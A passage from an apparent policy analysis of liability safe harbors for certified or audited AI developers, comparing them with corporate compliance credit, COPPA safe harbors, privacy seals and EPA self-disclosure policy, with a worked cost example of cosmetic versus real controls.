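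Laufer's evidence for the paradox is thin. He cites a survey of 1,694 large and medium-sized American firms in which 27 percent of respondents said their organization knowingly broke the law at least sometimes. That shows many firms misbehaved, but not that legal credit for compliance programs made them worse. His own classification of firms puts the most misconduct at those whose managers tolerate crime and spend little on compliance, and only moderate misconduct at those whose managers tolerate crime but spend heavily. This points to a narrower conclusion, that compliance spending at such firms may do some good, though less than its cost suggests.

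Laufer was writing about corporate crime, but the mechanism could also apply to AI audits. Instead of shifting blame to its employees, a developer would shift losses to injured people and perhaps blame to its auditor. It would have reason to do this if passing an audit cost less than being careful and officials couldn't tell whether it had been careful. Laufer thought prosecutors had no agreed way to recognize an effective compliance program, and AI auditors have a similar problem as long as they lack settled standards.

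In its analysis of SB 813, the California Senate Judiciary Committee warned of a "check-the-box" approach, in which certified developers would have little economic reason to look for new risks or do more than certification required. No certifier could anticipate every danger of a complex system, yet the original bill's near-immunity could have covered harms the certifier had never considered.

Arlen and Kraakman (1997) explain in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* that a company usually knows more than courts or regulators about how to prevent harm in its own business. Making the company pay for all the harm it causes gives it a reason to use that knowledge, and nobody else has to specify the right precautions in advance. A company that only has to meet a list of duties can ignore any danger the list leaves out.

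In *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*, Weil (2024) called for strict liability, under which creators of frontier models would pay for the harms those models cause even if they had taken reasonable care. In *Liability for AI Harms*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, he defended the broader view that liability law may be the best tool for shaping developers' decisions. He and Ball start from similar premises about incentives but reach nearly opposite conclusions. Liability would push developers to prevent misuse if they could do so at a reasonable cost. Otherwise, it would mostly make their products more expensive or keep them off the market.

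Immunity could also give companies that use AI a reason to avoid learning about its dangers. Under the original SB 813, only intentional misconduct would have defeated the protection, so a company that had investigated a danger would have been easier to sue than one that hadn't. The committee described a company that buys certified self-driving software, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If a car then killed a pedestrian, the family couldn't recover damages from the company or the software's developer, even if the certifier lost its designation.

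Ball points out that lawsuits also compensate people badly. Victims receive only about half of what defendants pay, and most of the rest goes to lawyers and administration. Under the federal program for vaccine injuries, about 85 percent of the money goes to victims. But Ball's outline includes no compensation fund, so a victim of misuse would have to sue the person who misused the model, who might be penniless or impossible to identify.

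The committee also expected a "race to the bottom", with certifiers lowering their standards to compete for customers. The Dispatch asked whether private AI regulators risked "another 2008", the financial crisis in which credit rating agencies had approved bad investments. Hadfield and Clark accept that private regulators might help their clients cheat, and that competition could fail if there were only two or three companies to regulate. There are few frontier developers, so a private regulator that lost one as a client could lose much of its income.

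Ball proposes that if a certified model caused major harm because a private regulator had supervised it poorly, the government could revoke that regulator's license, and every developer it had certified would lose legal protection. Developers would have a reason to avoid a regulator known for leniency. Ball calls this a blunt instrument, and it may be too blunt to use. If one regulator had certified most of the industry, revoking its license would expose many careful developers to lawsuits.

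### An illustrative calculation

A made-up example shows how the size of the protection affects a developer's choice. Suppose an AI system will cause $10 million of harm on average, and real safety controls would cost $3 million and reduce the expected harm to $4 million. The developer must pay for all the harm, as under strict liability. Without legal protection, it would install the controls, because its expected total cost would fall from $10 million to $7 million.

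Now suppose the developer can buy an audit for $0.5 million, and passing cuts its damages by a share *s*. If *s* is 0.5, passing halves the damages, and if *s* is 1, the developer is immune. A system with real controls always passes. The developer could instead adopt cosmetic controls, such as written policies that nobody follows, which cost nothing and prevent nothing but pass with probability *q*. Its expected costs, in millions of dollars, are:

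- with real controls, 3.5 + 4(1 − *s*)
- with cosmetic controls, 0.5 + 10(1 − *sq*)

Cosmetic controls are cheaper when their pass rate, *q*, is above 0.4 + 0.3/*s*. Under full immunity, that threshold is 70 percent. If passing halves the damages, cosmetic controls are never cheaper, because even a 100 percent pass rate only makes the costs equal. The table shows the costs when cosmetic controls pass 90 percent of the time.

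| Cut in damages for passing | Cost with real controls | Cost with cosmetic controls | Cheaper choice | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | $5.5 million | $6.0 million | Real | $4 million |
| Three-quarters | $4.5 million | $3.75 million | Cosmetic | $10 million |
| All | $3.5 million | $1.5 million | Cosmetic | $10 million |

Once the developer switches to cosmetic controls, expected harm returns to $10 million, the level without real controls. Under full immunity, victims would bear $9 million of that on average. The audit would leave them worse off than no audit, because an unaudited developer would have installed the real controls and paid for the remaining harm.

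Greater legal protection also increases demand for lenient auditors. Passing an audit saves a developer with cosmetic controls $5 million if it halves damages and $10 million if it brings immunity. Immunity would save a developer with real controls only $4 million. A voluntary scheme therefore attracts careless developers most, unless its auditors can identify and reject them.

A stricter audit lowers *q*, but it can't help with dangers the auditor never examines. Suppose the same system carries another $2 million of expected harm outside the audit's scope, which the developer could prevent for $0.5 million. A developer with full immunity would save nothing by preventing it. If passing the audit halved all damages, prevention would still save the developer $1 million, more than the $0.5 million it costs. Legislators could also avoid the problem by protecting developers only against claims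 for harms the audit covered.

The results are similar under ordinary negligence law. If courts never made mistakes, a developer with real controls would owe nothing and could skip the audit, so its total cost would be $3 million. With full immunity available, cosmetic controls would still cost less than real ones if they passed the audit more than 75 percent of the time. Courts do make mistakes, which is the best reason for giving careful developers some protection. Ball's exceptions for deceit and gross negligence would also help, since a plaintiff might defeat the immunity by proving that the controls were a sham, though she would first have to find the proof.

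### What the calculation leaves out

Reputation could keep a developer careful even if nobody could sue it. In the full-immunity row of the table, cosmetic controls save the developer $2 million, so it would still choose real ones if the additional injuries would cost it more than that in lost sales. Ball expects reputation to matter a great deal to companies that sell AI to large businesses. But a certificate might reassure those customers after an accident, which would protect a careless developer's reputation.

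Bankruptcy makes liability a weaker deterrent than the example suggests. Suppose the $10 million of expected harm comes from a 1 percent chance of a $1 billion accident, and real controls reduce that chance to 0.4 percent. A developer with $200 million in assets can't lose more than $200 million. The controls would save it only $1.2 million on average, so it wouldn't spend $3 million on them, even without legal protection.

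An insurer might solve part of this problem by requiring controls before covering the developer. But in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Weil and Arnold (2025) argue that insurance probably won't work without liability. A developer that victims can't sue has little reason to insure against their claims, so protecting it from lawsuits could also remove the insurer's influence. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) emphasize that even liability and insurance together have limits as a way to make AI safe.

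Some harms would be too large for any company to pay for. If an accident did $1 trillion of damage, a developer worth $100 billion could cover at most a tenth of it. Immunity would do less to weaken the developer's incentive to be careful in such a case, because the threat of damages was already too small. It would also be a poor reward for accepting an audit, because the developer would gain relatively little from protection against damages it could never pay in full. Trading protection for audits therefore works worst for the disasters that most worry supporters of frontier AI regulation. Required audits don't have this weakness, since they don't depend on developers wanting the reward.

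### Making it pay to find and report faults

The example also assumes that every injury leads to a claim. In practice, many faults are discovered only if a company looks for them, and looking can increase what it owes. Arlen and Kraakman model this problem mathematically for companies whose employees break the law. Monitoring deters some violations, but it also produces evidence of those that still happen. If the added evidence increases a company's expected fines by more than deterrence reduces them, the company does better by not monitoring at all.

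Suppose a company without monitoring commits ten violations a year and the authorities discover two. With monitoring, it commits six and they discover three. Monitoring prevents four violations but costs the company one more fine. Raising the fine only makes monitoring less attractive. An AI developer has the same problem if its safety tests create records that plaintiffs can use against it.

Arlen and Kraakman recommend high penalties with a large discount for companies that monitor themselves and report what they find. Even a company that did everything right would pay a penalty equal to the harm divided by the probability of detection. If a violation does $1 million of harm and half of such violations are detected, the discounted penalty is $2 million, so the company pays for the full harm on average.

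If the authorities would discover only a quarter of the violations that a company had found and hidden, the penalty for a hidden violation must be at least four times the $2 million penalty for a reported one, or $8 million. With a smaller penalty, the company would save money on average by hiding violations.

The remaining payment also discourages companies from selling products that do more harm than good. Suppose the AI system in the earlier example would earn $6 million before the costs of controls, audits and damages. A fully liable developer would not release it, because controls and damages would cost $7 million. An immune developer with real controls would pay only $3.5 million, so it would release the system. Even with an accurate audit and real controls, the system would cost society more than it was worth.

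Immunity for passing an audit differs from Arlen and Kraakman's recommendation because it removes the payment a company would still owe and rewards a clean result instead of the discovery of a fault. The Texas defense for companies that find their own violations is closer to the recommendation, although a company that qualifies may pay nothing.

Arlen and Kraakman's results are theoretical and mainly concern deliberate wrongdoing by employees. They say the analysis also applies to accidents, with some changes, and that private lawsuits raise further problems, such as unjustified suits. Nobody knows how likely most AI faults are to come to light, so courts couldn't calculate the ideal penalties. But courts wouldn't need a precise figure under one version of the scheme, which adds a surcharge for concealment. Any surcharge above the minimum would make reporting a fault cheaper than hiding it,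 as long as courts could reliably tell which companies had hidden one.

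## Has credit for compliance programs made companies behave better?

Compliance credit has persuaded many American companies to set up programs, but there is little evidence that it has made them break the law less often. The credit is a lighter penalty, or no charge at all, for a company that had a system to prevent violations. Federal judges have been able to give it since 1991, so it has a much longer record than AI audits. Judges and prosecutors face the same difficulty as AI auditors in deciding from outside whether a company's precautions are real.

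### How the sentencing credit works

The US Sentencing Commission, an independent agency in the judicial branch, writes the guidelines that federal judges use to sentence convicted companies. Its 1986 draft suggested basing fines on how harmful a crime was and how likely the authorities were to detect it, which is close to what Arlen and Kraakman later recommended. The commission instead adopted fines based on the seriousness of the crime and the company's culpability, with discounts for companies that police themselves. *The Organizational Sentencing Guidelines* (Grilli, Maass and Ray, 2022), the commission's thirty-year review, recounts this history.

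The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentencing of Organizations* (2025) lists the current criteria for an "effective compliance and ethics program." The company needs standards and procedures for preventing crime, a board that oversees the program, a senior manager responsible for it, and staff with enough resources and direct access to the board. It must also train employees, monitor and audit for crime, let people report suspicions without fear of retaliation, and discipline offenders. The audits can be internal, and the commentary mentions an outside adviser only as an option after a company has found a crime. A program can qualify even if it failed to stop the crime in question, since otherwise no convicted company could get the credit.

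To set the fine, the judge starts with a base fine, which is the largest of three amounts: a figure from a table of offense levels, the company's gain from the crime, and any loss the company caused intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. The judge then calculates a culpability score, which starts at 5 and rises if, for example, senior managers took part or the company obstructed justice. An effective compliance program lowers the score by 3 points. The fine is between 1.0 and 2.0 times the base fine at a score of 5, and between 0.4 and 0.8 times at a score of 2, so a company whose score falls from 5 to 2 has both ends of its range cut by 60 percent.

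Amendments that took effect on November 1, 2026, raised the base fines. According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Inflationary Adjustment* (2026), the inflation adjustment revised only the base fine table in the chapter on organizations, leaving the culpability score and the multipliers unchanged. An offense at level 27 now carries a base fine of $10 million, up from $8.5 million. A company's other conduct also changes its fine range.

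| What the company did | Score | Multipliers | Fine range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing that earns a reduction | 5 | 1.0–2.0 | $10–20 million |
| Had an effective program | 2 | 0.4–0.8 | $4–8 million |
| Cooperated fully and accepted responsibility | 3 | 0.6–1.2 | $6–12 million |
| Had a program, cooperated and accepted responsibility | 0 | 0.05–0.2 | $0.5–2 million |
| Reported the crime promptly, cooperated and accepted responsibility | 0 | 0.05–0.2 | $0.5–2 million |

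A company gets more credit for reporting a crime than for having a compliance program. If it reports early, it already has the lowest multipliers, so a program can't lower them further. For that company, a program is useful mainly because it may find the crime before anyone else does.

A company loses the credit if it unreasonably delays telling the authorities about a crime it has discovered. It usually also loses the credit if a senior manager took part in the crime, condoned it or deliberately ignored it. It can still keep the credit in that case if its compliance staff report directly to the board, its program caught the crime before outsiders were likely to, it promptly reported the crime, and none of the compliance staff were involved. If the company has fewer than 200 employees, a senior manager's involvement instead creates a rebuttable presumption that its program was not effective.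 California's SB 813, in its 2025 version, would have created a presumption in the company's favor.

The credit also doesn't reduce victims' compensation. The judge must still order the company to repair the harm where practicable, and must add to the fine any profit from the crime that the company hasn't given up. Because even a company with an excellent program must pay for the damage, the credit is much less dangerous than the immunity that some AI bills offered.

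### How often judges give it

Grilli and colleagues report that only 11 of the 4,946 organizations that federal courts sentenced between fiscal years 1992 and 2021 received sentencing credit for an effective compliance program. Nearly 90 percent of the organizations had no program.

The denominator is somewhat misleading because it includes environmental crimes, which made up 24 percent of the cases and aren't covered by the fine formula. Without them, the rate is still only about 3 in 1,000. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Culpability Factors for Sentenced Organizations* records courts applying the formula in 36 of 110 cases in fiscal year 2025, and one of those 36 organizations had an effective program.

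Grilli and colleagues' figures can't show whether the lack of a program contributes to companies being prosecuted, as the researchers suggest it may. About 70 percent of the sentenced organizations had fewer than 50 employees, and small firms often have no formal program whether or not they commit crimes. A fair test would compare the sentenced firms with similar firms that had not been convicted. The same figures would appear if programs did nothing to prevent crime but persuaded prosecutors not to charge companies.

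The review calls the widespread acceptance of the commission's program criteria the guidelines' most significant achievement. An advisory group similarly concluded in 2003 that the guidelines had encouraged companies to develop programs. Both conclusions are about the adoption of programs and don't measure whether companies committed fewer crimes. Judges also give the credit so rarely that it can hardly be the main return companies expect on their compliance spending.

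### The larger reward comes from prosecutors

A sentencing discount helps a company only after it has been convicted. Prosecutors can spare a company from conviction, which may matter more than the fine if it depends on government contracts or licenses. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) lists the adequacy and effectiveness of a company's program among the factors prosecutors weigh in deciding whether to bring charges and in negotiating settlements. They consider the program both at the time of the crime and at the time of their decision, so a company can improve its position by repairing a bad program during the investigation.

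The U.S. Department of Justice tells prosecutors to ask whether a company's compliance program is well designed, whether the company applies it in good faith with enough resources and authority, and whether it works in practice. These are the right questions, but the company under investigation holds most of the evidence needed to answer them. Investigations that end without charges often leave no public record, so researchers can't easily check how well prosecutors judge programs.

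Since March 2026, a department-wide policy has made disclosure more valuable. Companies that voluntarily report misconduct, cooperate fully and fix the problem in time can avoid charges, penalties and a court-approved or government-imposed monitor, unless there are aggravating circumstances such as pervasive misconduct, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026). A second tier of the policy, described by Paul, Weiss (2026), takes 50 to 75 percent off the low end of the guidelines' fine range. For the company in the table that cooperated but had no program, that would mean a fine of $1.5 million to $3 million. Companies can't disclose misconduct they never look for, so the policy gives them a reason to run a compliance program that finds it.

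The department added questions about AI to its guidance in September 2024, and *AI and Corporate Compliance* (Blikshteyn, Newman and Issar, 2026) was still advising companies to follow them in March 2026. Prosecutors ask what technology a company uses, whether it has assessed the risks, and whether it has taken suitable steps to reduce them. Nicole Argentieri, then head of the department's Criminal Division, gave the example of a company vulnerable to false approvals and documents generated by AI (Bloomberg Law, *DOJ Gives Prosecutors AI Risk Assessment Rules for Company Talks*).

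Her example concerns crime at a company that uses AI, such as an employee using a chatbot to forge the paperwork for a bribe. A developer could have excellent controls against such crimes and still sell a model that gives patients dangerous advice. An outside audit of the model would help with prosecutors only if it was relevant to a possible crime.

### Krawiec's case against the credit

American law reduces liability for companies with "effective" compliance programs in fields from securities to employment discrimination. Kimberly Krawiec's *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003) argued that this approach rests on an unverified assumption that such programs reduce misconduct. Courts and regulators have great difficulty telling which programs are effective, especially after something has gone wrong. They can see a code of conduct, a training schedule and a telephone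 hotline, but a company can adopt all of these without changing how it does business, which is what the title means by "cosmetic compliance".

Some companies have reason to do this. Breaking the law can be profitable if penalties are low or detection is unlikely. Managers may also gain from misconduct, for example through bonuses, while shareholders bear most of the losses. Krawiec doesn't think most managers act this way. She also worries that honest companies have to spend more on compliance than they need to, because the law treats companies without compliance programs so harshly.

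Her evidence on ethics codes is her weakest, as she partly acknowledges. Studies disagree about whether codes affect behavior, and many rely on what employees say about themselves. In one of the more careful studies, Mark Schwartz (2001) interviewed 57 employees at four large Canadian companies. They couldn't name specific times the code had changed what they did, and some had never looked at it. Schwartz concluded that codes may have the potential to change behavior but do so only "on very rare occasions".

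Krawiec found only three large studies of fuller programs, and none showed that the programs deterred violations. M. Cash Mathews (1987) examined actions that four federal agencies took against 485 corporations between 1973 and 1980 and found little relationship between violations and codes of conduct, even codes with enforcement mechanisms. Some features, such as requiring employees to sign statements that they had complied, were associated with more violations. These data are evidence that codes did little, but they predate the sentencing guidelines, so they can't show whether the later credit made companies' programs more cosmetic.

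The most relevant of the three is by McKendall, DeMarr and Jones-Rikkers (2002), who compared companies' programs with their records of workplace safety violations over time. The records came from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency that inspects workplaces, so the study did not depend on employees' accounts. Programs resembling the one in the guidelines had no effect on violations overall. Companies with more of the recommended features had more willful and repeat violations, the kinds that managers are most likely to know about. The researchers speculated that some companies might be using programs to hide managers' involvement or to reduce the company's liability.

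Laufer's paradox, that compliance programs may increase crime, could explain this result, but there are more innocent explanations. A company with a bad safety record has good reason to set up a program. A written program might also help inspectors show that managers knew the rule they were breaking, which could turn an ordinary violation into a willful one. The study is better evidence that programs didn't reduce violations than that they caused them.

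The three studies also don't directly test Krawiec's main claim. Her argument about legal credit depends on whether courts can tell real programs from cosmetic ones, and none of the studies looked at courts. If half of all programs were real and half were cosmetic, the average program might show little effect even though the real ones worked well.

### Judges who accepted the procedure as proof

In *When Organizations Rule* (2011), Lauren Edelman and colleagues studied how judges treated employers' internal procedures, such as grievance systems and anti-discrimination policies. They used a random sample of 1,024 federal opinions in employment discrimination cases from 1965 to 1999. A judge might only mention a procedure, or might consider it relevant to whether the employer had discriminated. The researchers focused on judges who went further and inferred fair treatment from the existence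 of a procedure without looking closely at whether it worked. This deference, as they called it, became more common over the period and was most likely when the plaintiff had little power.

The cases that Krawiec collected show how this can happen. In 1998 the Supreme Court created an affirmative defense for some employers whose supervisors harass staff. The employer has to prove that it took reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment, and that the employee unreasonably failed to use the procedures available. Some lower courts came close to treating a policy as enough, though the Supreme Court hadn't said it was. In *Idusuyi v. Tennessee*, an appeals court ruled for the employer because it had a policy, a complaint procedure that the plaintiff hadn't used, and a two-hour training session. In *Madray v. Publix*, an employee had complained informally to three managers, but another appeals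 court found that the company didn't know about the harassment because its policy named different people to receive complaints.

Some of the procedures in Edelman's sample probably worked, and a judge who deferred to one of those may have reached the right result for a poor reason. The sample also leaves out disputes that settled without an opinion, and it ends just after the 1998 decisions, so it offers little evidence of their effect. Even so, it supports Krawiec where her own evidence was thinnest, because judges who don't examine whether a procedure works can't be distinguishing real procedures from cosmetic ones.

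### The programs that were followed by change

Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006), in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, give the best reason not to dismiss compliance programs altogether. They studied 708 private workplaces from 1971 to 2002, whether or not anyone had accused them of discrimination. They combined the workplaces' reports to the federal government on the makeup of their staff with a survey of their employment practices to see whether the share of white women, Black women and Black men in management rose after an employer adopted each practice.

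Diversity training and evaluating managers on diversity had the least effect, while mentoring and networking programs had modest effects. The broadest gains followed when employers made someone responsible for results, for example by appointing a diversity committee or full-time staff. These employers also got better results from training, mentoring and the other practices.

Employers that give someone this responsibility may care more about the result to begin with, and following the same workplaces over time only partly corrects for that. Promotions are also a narrow measure, since a workplace can promote more women and still discriminate in pay. But a manager who has to answer for the figures has a reason to ask why they aren't improving, while a company can hold a training session without changing any decision.

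This finding also slightly weakens the workplace safety study. McKendall and her coauthors measured every recommended feature of a program except the appointment of a specific person to run it, which is the kind of feature Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly found most useful. Nobody can tell from McKendall's data whether programs with a responsible manager would have reduced safety violations.

### How far this carries over to AI audits

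The findings about judges apply most directly to AI audits, because the same courts will hear claims against AI developers and employers that use AI. Complex software is at least as hard to assess as a grievance procedure, so a busy judge may be just as tempted to treat the existence of an audit as evidence of care. California's employment regulations guard against this better than SB 813 because they list the quality of the testing as a factor to consider, while SB 813 leaves the judge to decide how closely to examine an audit.

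The evidence on conduct applies less well to AI audits. Most of the sentenced organizations were small and all were guilty, whereas frontier developers are few, large and mostly not accused of crimes. The programs in these studies were also internal. A third-party audit is supposed to solve the problem Krawiec described by bringing in an outsider who can see whether the company follows its own procedures. Her argument is much weaker if courts can tell a thorough audit from a superficial one. If they can't, companies can copy the outward features of a good audit as easily as those of a good compliance program.

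Given the finding about responsibility, an auditor who checked that a developer has a safety policy and a training course would be checking the things least likely to matter. Illinois's law goes further by requiring the auditor to assess whether senior staff have real power to carry out the developer's safety framework. An auditor could test this by looking for a release that senior staff had delayed and checking what happened to those people afterward.

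Even weak legal rewards may create a large market for audits. Companies built compliance programs for thirty years, although judges gave the sentencing credit only 11 times. Prosecutors' discretion explains part of this, but Krawiec also blames lawyers and consultants, who told clients that uncertain court decisions were absolute requirements. Advisers could similarly overstate SB 813's single sentence about evidence. A boom in AI audits after 2027 would therefore be poor evidence that the law was making AI safer.

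The sentencing guidelines contain one safeguard that drafters of AI laws could copy. A company that discovers a crime and delays reporting it loses credit for its compliance program, however good the program looks. Under an equivalent rule for AI, a developer that delayed reporting a serious audit finding would lose any legal benefit from the audit. A court could apply that rule by comparing the dates when the developer received and reported the finding, without judging the quality of the audit.

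## Have safe harbors tied to certification or self-audit reduced harm?

Safe harbors that reward certification have a poor record where researchers have tested certified products. Certified children's apps protected personal data no better than other apps, and websites with the best-known privacy seal were more likely to be untrustworthy than sites without it. A federal environmental program that rewards companies for reporting and correcting their own violations has had better results, though mainly at facilities that already had clean records. The table compares these three American regimes with Ohio's data-breach law.

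| Regime | What a company must do | What it gains | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's privacy | Follow a private program that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has approved | The FTC generally treats it as obeying the law | The private program, which the company pays |
| Web privacy seals | Meet a private certifier's standards | A seal to show customers, but no formal legal protection | The certifier, which the company pays |
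| Environmental self-audits | Find, report and repair its own violation | A much smaller penalty | The company, then the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) |
| Data breaches in Ohio | Follow a recognized security framework | A defense against some lawsuits | Nobody, until someone sues |

### Certified children's apps

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) limits what websites and apps can collect from children under 13, and usually requires a parent's verifiable consent before they collect personal information. Operators can join a private safe harbor program. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Approves New COPPA Safe Harbor Program*, the FTC, the main federal consumer protection agency, may approve a program only if it protects children at least as well as the FTC's own rule and can monitor its members effectively. Members don't get immunity, but the FTC is slower to take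 formal action against them.

Reyes, Wijesekera and colleagues (2018), in *Won't Somebody Think of the Children?*, tested 5,855 popular free Android apps for children. They ran each app for ten minutes, with software tapping and swiping at random, on a phone that recorded what data the app read and where it sent that data. No parent was there to consent, and if random tapping could make an app send the phone's location, a child's tapping could too.

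Only two of the seven approved programs published lists of what they had certified, so the researchers searched the web for seals and privacy policies and found 237 certified apps.

| What the app did without a parent's consent | Certified apps | Full set of apps |
|---|---|---|
| Sent GPS location | 3.4% | 3.1% |
| Sent an email address | 1.7% | 1.8% |
| Collected Wi-Fi details that can reveal location | 6.3% | 3.0% |
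| Sent any location or contact information | 10.1% | 4.8% |
| Sent identifiers to services whose terms forbid use in children's apps | 32.9% | 18.8% |

These are potential violations, because automated tests can't determine whether a COPPA exemption applies. But the exemptions are open to every app, so they probably don't explain why certified apps did no better.

Much of the gap in location and contact information came from apps certified by TRUSTe. It had certified 24 of the 237 apps, and 10 of those sent such information. The Children's Advertising Review Unit and the Entertainment Software Rating Board had together certified 109 apps, and only 2 of those did. The numbers are small, but they suggest that some certifiers were more careful than others, or had more careful clients.

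The comparison shows that parents couldn't rely on a certificate to find a safer app, and that the FTC had little reason to be more lenient with certified developers. It can't show that certification made any app worse, because developers that sought it may have had apps with more advertising and more data to protect, and certification could have improved apps that started out even worse.

Many of the problems came from advertising and analytics code that developers had built into their apps. Reyes and colleagues suspect that many violations were accidental, because advertising software often chooses, while the app is running, which companies receive a user's data. A certifier could catch this by running the app, but not by reading only the privacy policy. The researchers' system could test about 1,000 apps a day on eight phones.

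The Bloomberg Law article *FTC Safe Harbors Work for Children's Online Privacy Protection* disputed the findings and pointed out that Serge Egelman, one of the researchers, had founded a company that scans apps for privacy problems. That is a conflict of interest, but other researchers could repeat the tests. Certifiers also have a conflict of interest, since their members pay them.

The FTC was slow to act against a weak program run by Aristotle International, which it had approved in 2012. In 2021 FTC staff warned Aristotle about how it monitored its members, and on June 1 Aristotle said it was leaving. The FTC removed it from the approved list on August 4, the first time it had removed any program, according to Millar and Marshall (2021). Companies that had paid Aristotle lost their favorable treatment. In the FTC announcement, a senior official blamed a "clear conflict of interest" in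 how such programs are funded.

Reyes and colleagues could find only one app that Aristotle had certified. A certifier that covered most of an industry would probably be harder to remove than Aristotle was, which is the difficulty with Ball's plan for AI.

Uncertified companies also faced little risk of enforcement. The Center for Digital Democracy, an advocacy group, counted only 31 FTC enforcement actions in COPPA's first 20 years. A safe harbor gives companies little reason to improve if they are unlikely to be penalized outside it.

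In 2025 the FTC changed its rule to require safe harbor programs to publish their membership lists and report more about their work to the agency. The lists won't change who pays the certifiers, but they should make it much easier for outsiders to recheck certified companies, since they will no longer have to find them by searching for seals.

### Why the TRUSTe seal attracted worse sites

TRUSTe was best known for a privacy seal that ordinary websites displayed to reassure customers. The seal was not strictly a safe harbor. But the FTC endorsed such seals in 1999 as an alternative to comprehensive regulation (Benjamin Edelman, *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, 2009), so they may have helped the whole industry avoid new rules.

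Edelman examined about half a million of the web's most popular sites, using data from the company SiteAdvisor to measure trustworthiness. SiteAdvisor's software automatically visited each site, gave it a new email address to see how much junk mail followed, and installed its downloads on a virtual computer to look for spyware. By this measure, 5.4 percent of sites with TRUSTe's seal (50 of 924) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5 percent of sites without it.

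Edelman attributed the difference to adverse selection, in which an offer mostly attracts the people its maker least wants. Bad drivers, for example, have more reason than good ones to buy extra car insurance. Similarly, a dishonest website may gain more from a seal than an honest one that customers already trust. If the certifier can't tell them apart, dishonest sites will be more likely to join.

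A seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites are more likely to hold it than untrustworthy ones. In Edelman's data, 0.17 percent of trustworthy sites held TRUSTe's seal, compared with 0.38 percent of untrustworthy ones, so seeing the seal should have made a visitor slightly more suspicious of the site.

Part of the problem was TRUSTe's standard, which allowed sites to send large amounts of email or offer adware. SiteAdvisor penalized both, so some of the 50 sites may have met TRUSTe's standard honestly, just as the DNA software audits could comply with a weak standard. Edelman also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. He did check whether TRUSTe's members did badly only because they ran more complicated sites, and the difference remained when he compared only sites with downloads or email sign-up forms.

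In response to an early version of the study, TRUSTe (2006) said that 12 percent of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. Both claims could be true without contradicting Edelman, because a site can improve and still be worse than average. But the changes could be to a site's written policies as well as its practices, and TRUSTe did little once a site had joined. Edelman found that TRUSTe had received 3,416 complaints about members since January 2003 and had not required any changes in response.

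TRUSTe's stricter competitor, BBBOnLine, investigated applicants in more detail. Only 3 of its 287 certified sites in the sample were untrustworthy, although a difference that small could be due to chance. Few sites joined, and BBBOnLine eventually closed its privacy program to new applicants. TRUSTe earned a fee only when it approved a site. Researchers later tested this incentive directly with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India.

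In 2014 the FTC accused TRUSTe of skipping more than 1,000 annual recertifications between 2006 and 2013 while telling the public that it recertified members every year. TRUSTe settled for $200,000, about as much as 25 members would have paid at its top annual fee in 2009. The FTC only had to show that TRUSTe hadn't done the work it advertised, so it could prove its case without judging the quality of any certification.

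### Reporting and repairing pollution violations

Since 1995 the EPA has cut penalties for companies that find, report and correct their own violations of environmental law. A company must tell the agency in writing within 21 days of discovering a possible violation, usually correct it within 60 days, and take steps to prevent another. It must also report the violation before regulators would probably have found it themselves. According to the EPA, repeat violations and those that caused serious harm don't qualify.

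Environmental penalties usually have one part based on the severity of the violation and another based on what the company saved by breaking the law. A company that meets all nine conditions of the EPA's audit policy pays nothing for severity, but the EPA can still collect the savings. If the company meets every condition except finding the violation through systematic checks, the severity part is reduced by only 75 percent.

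Suppose a factory saved $200,000 by not installing a filter, and the penalty for severity is $500,000. If inspectors find the violation, the factory owes $700,000. If the factory found it through an audit and met the other conditions, it owes at most $200,000. If it found the violation by luck, it owes $325,000. An honest company gets a large discount but doesn't profit from breaking the law.

About 28,000 facilities reported violations under EPA self-disclosure policies between 1995 and 2020, according to the law firm Goldberg Segalla. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues, 2002) found that companies typically reported minor violations, more often of reporting rules than of emissions limits. Correcting these violations can't have prevented much pollution directly, so the policies' value depends mostly on whether participating companies become more careful in general.

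Toffel and Short (2008) tested this in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* by counting "one-time releases", which are toxic emissions outside normal operations, such as those from a ruptured tank. Regular audits could plausibly prevent such accidents by catching poor maintenance or lapsed training.

Better-run facilities may be more likely to report violations, so Toffel and Short matched each facility that reported with others in the same industry that had not. Matched facilities had the same number of inspections and violations, and the same enforcement record, in each of the two previous years. The sample had 19,986 facilities, 688 of which had reported violations. They then compared how each facility's record changed over time, so permanent differences between facilities could not explain the result. Accident trends in the two groups had been similar before the reporting.

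After reporting a violation, facilities had 20 percent fewer one-time releases than expected from the comparison group, or about 0.35 fewer a year in a sample that had averaged 1.7. Facilities with clean records in the year of disclosure and the two years before it had 23 percent fewer. Those with recent violations or enforcement actions had 7 percent fewer, which could easily be due to chance.

Inspectors seem to have rewarded the facilities that deserved it. They visited disclosing facilities with clean records 23 percent less often than similar facilities that hadn't disclosed, but did not clearly reduce visits to disclosing facilities with poor records. In the published version of the study, Toffel and Short (2011) concluded that disclosing firms improved their compliance and environmental performance, so the lighter enforcement was justified.

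Matching can't fully correct for self-selection. A new plant manager who decides to clean up might start reporting violations and replace old tanks in the same year, and a study would credit the policy with both changes. Facilities also report their own toxic releases, although one that had just begun reporting its violations seems unlikely to have started hiding spills.

Other evidence is less encouraging. Among 178 chemical facilities, those that used the EPA's policy and those that didn't had similar emissions trends afterward. Among hazardous-waste generators in Michigan, auditing had no significant effect on long-term compliance. These results don't directly contradict Toffel and Short's, since total emissions and hazardous-waste violations are different outcomes from accidents, but they suggest that any benefit is limited to certain kinds of harm.

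### Defenses for companies that suffer data breaches

Ohio's 2018 law gives a company an affirmative defense against lawsuits claiming that its poor security caused a data breach. The company must show that it had a written security program, followed it, and based it on a recognized framework, such as NIST's. Smaller companies can have simpler programs. The defense applies to negligence and similar claims, but not to breach-of-contract claims.

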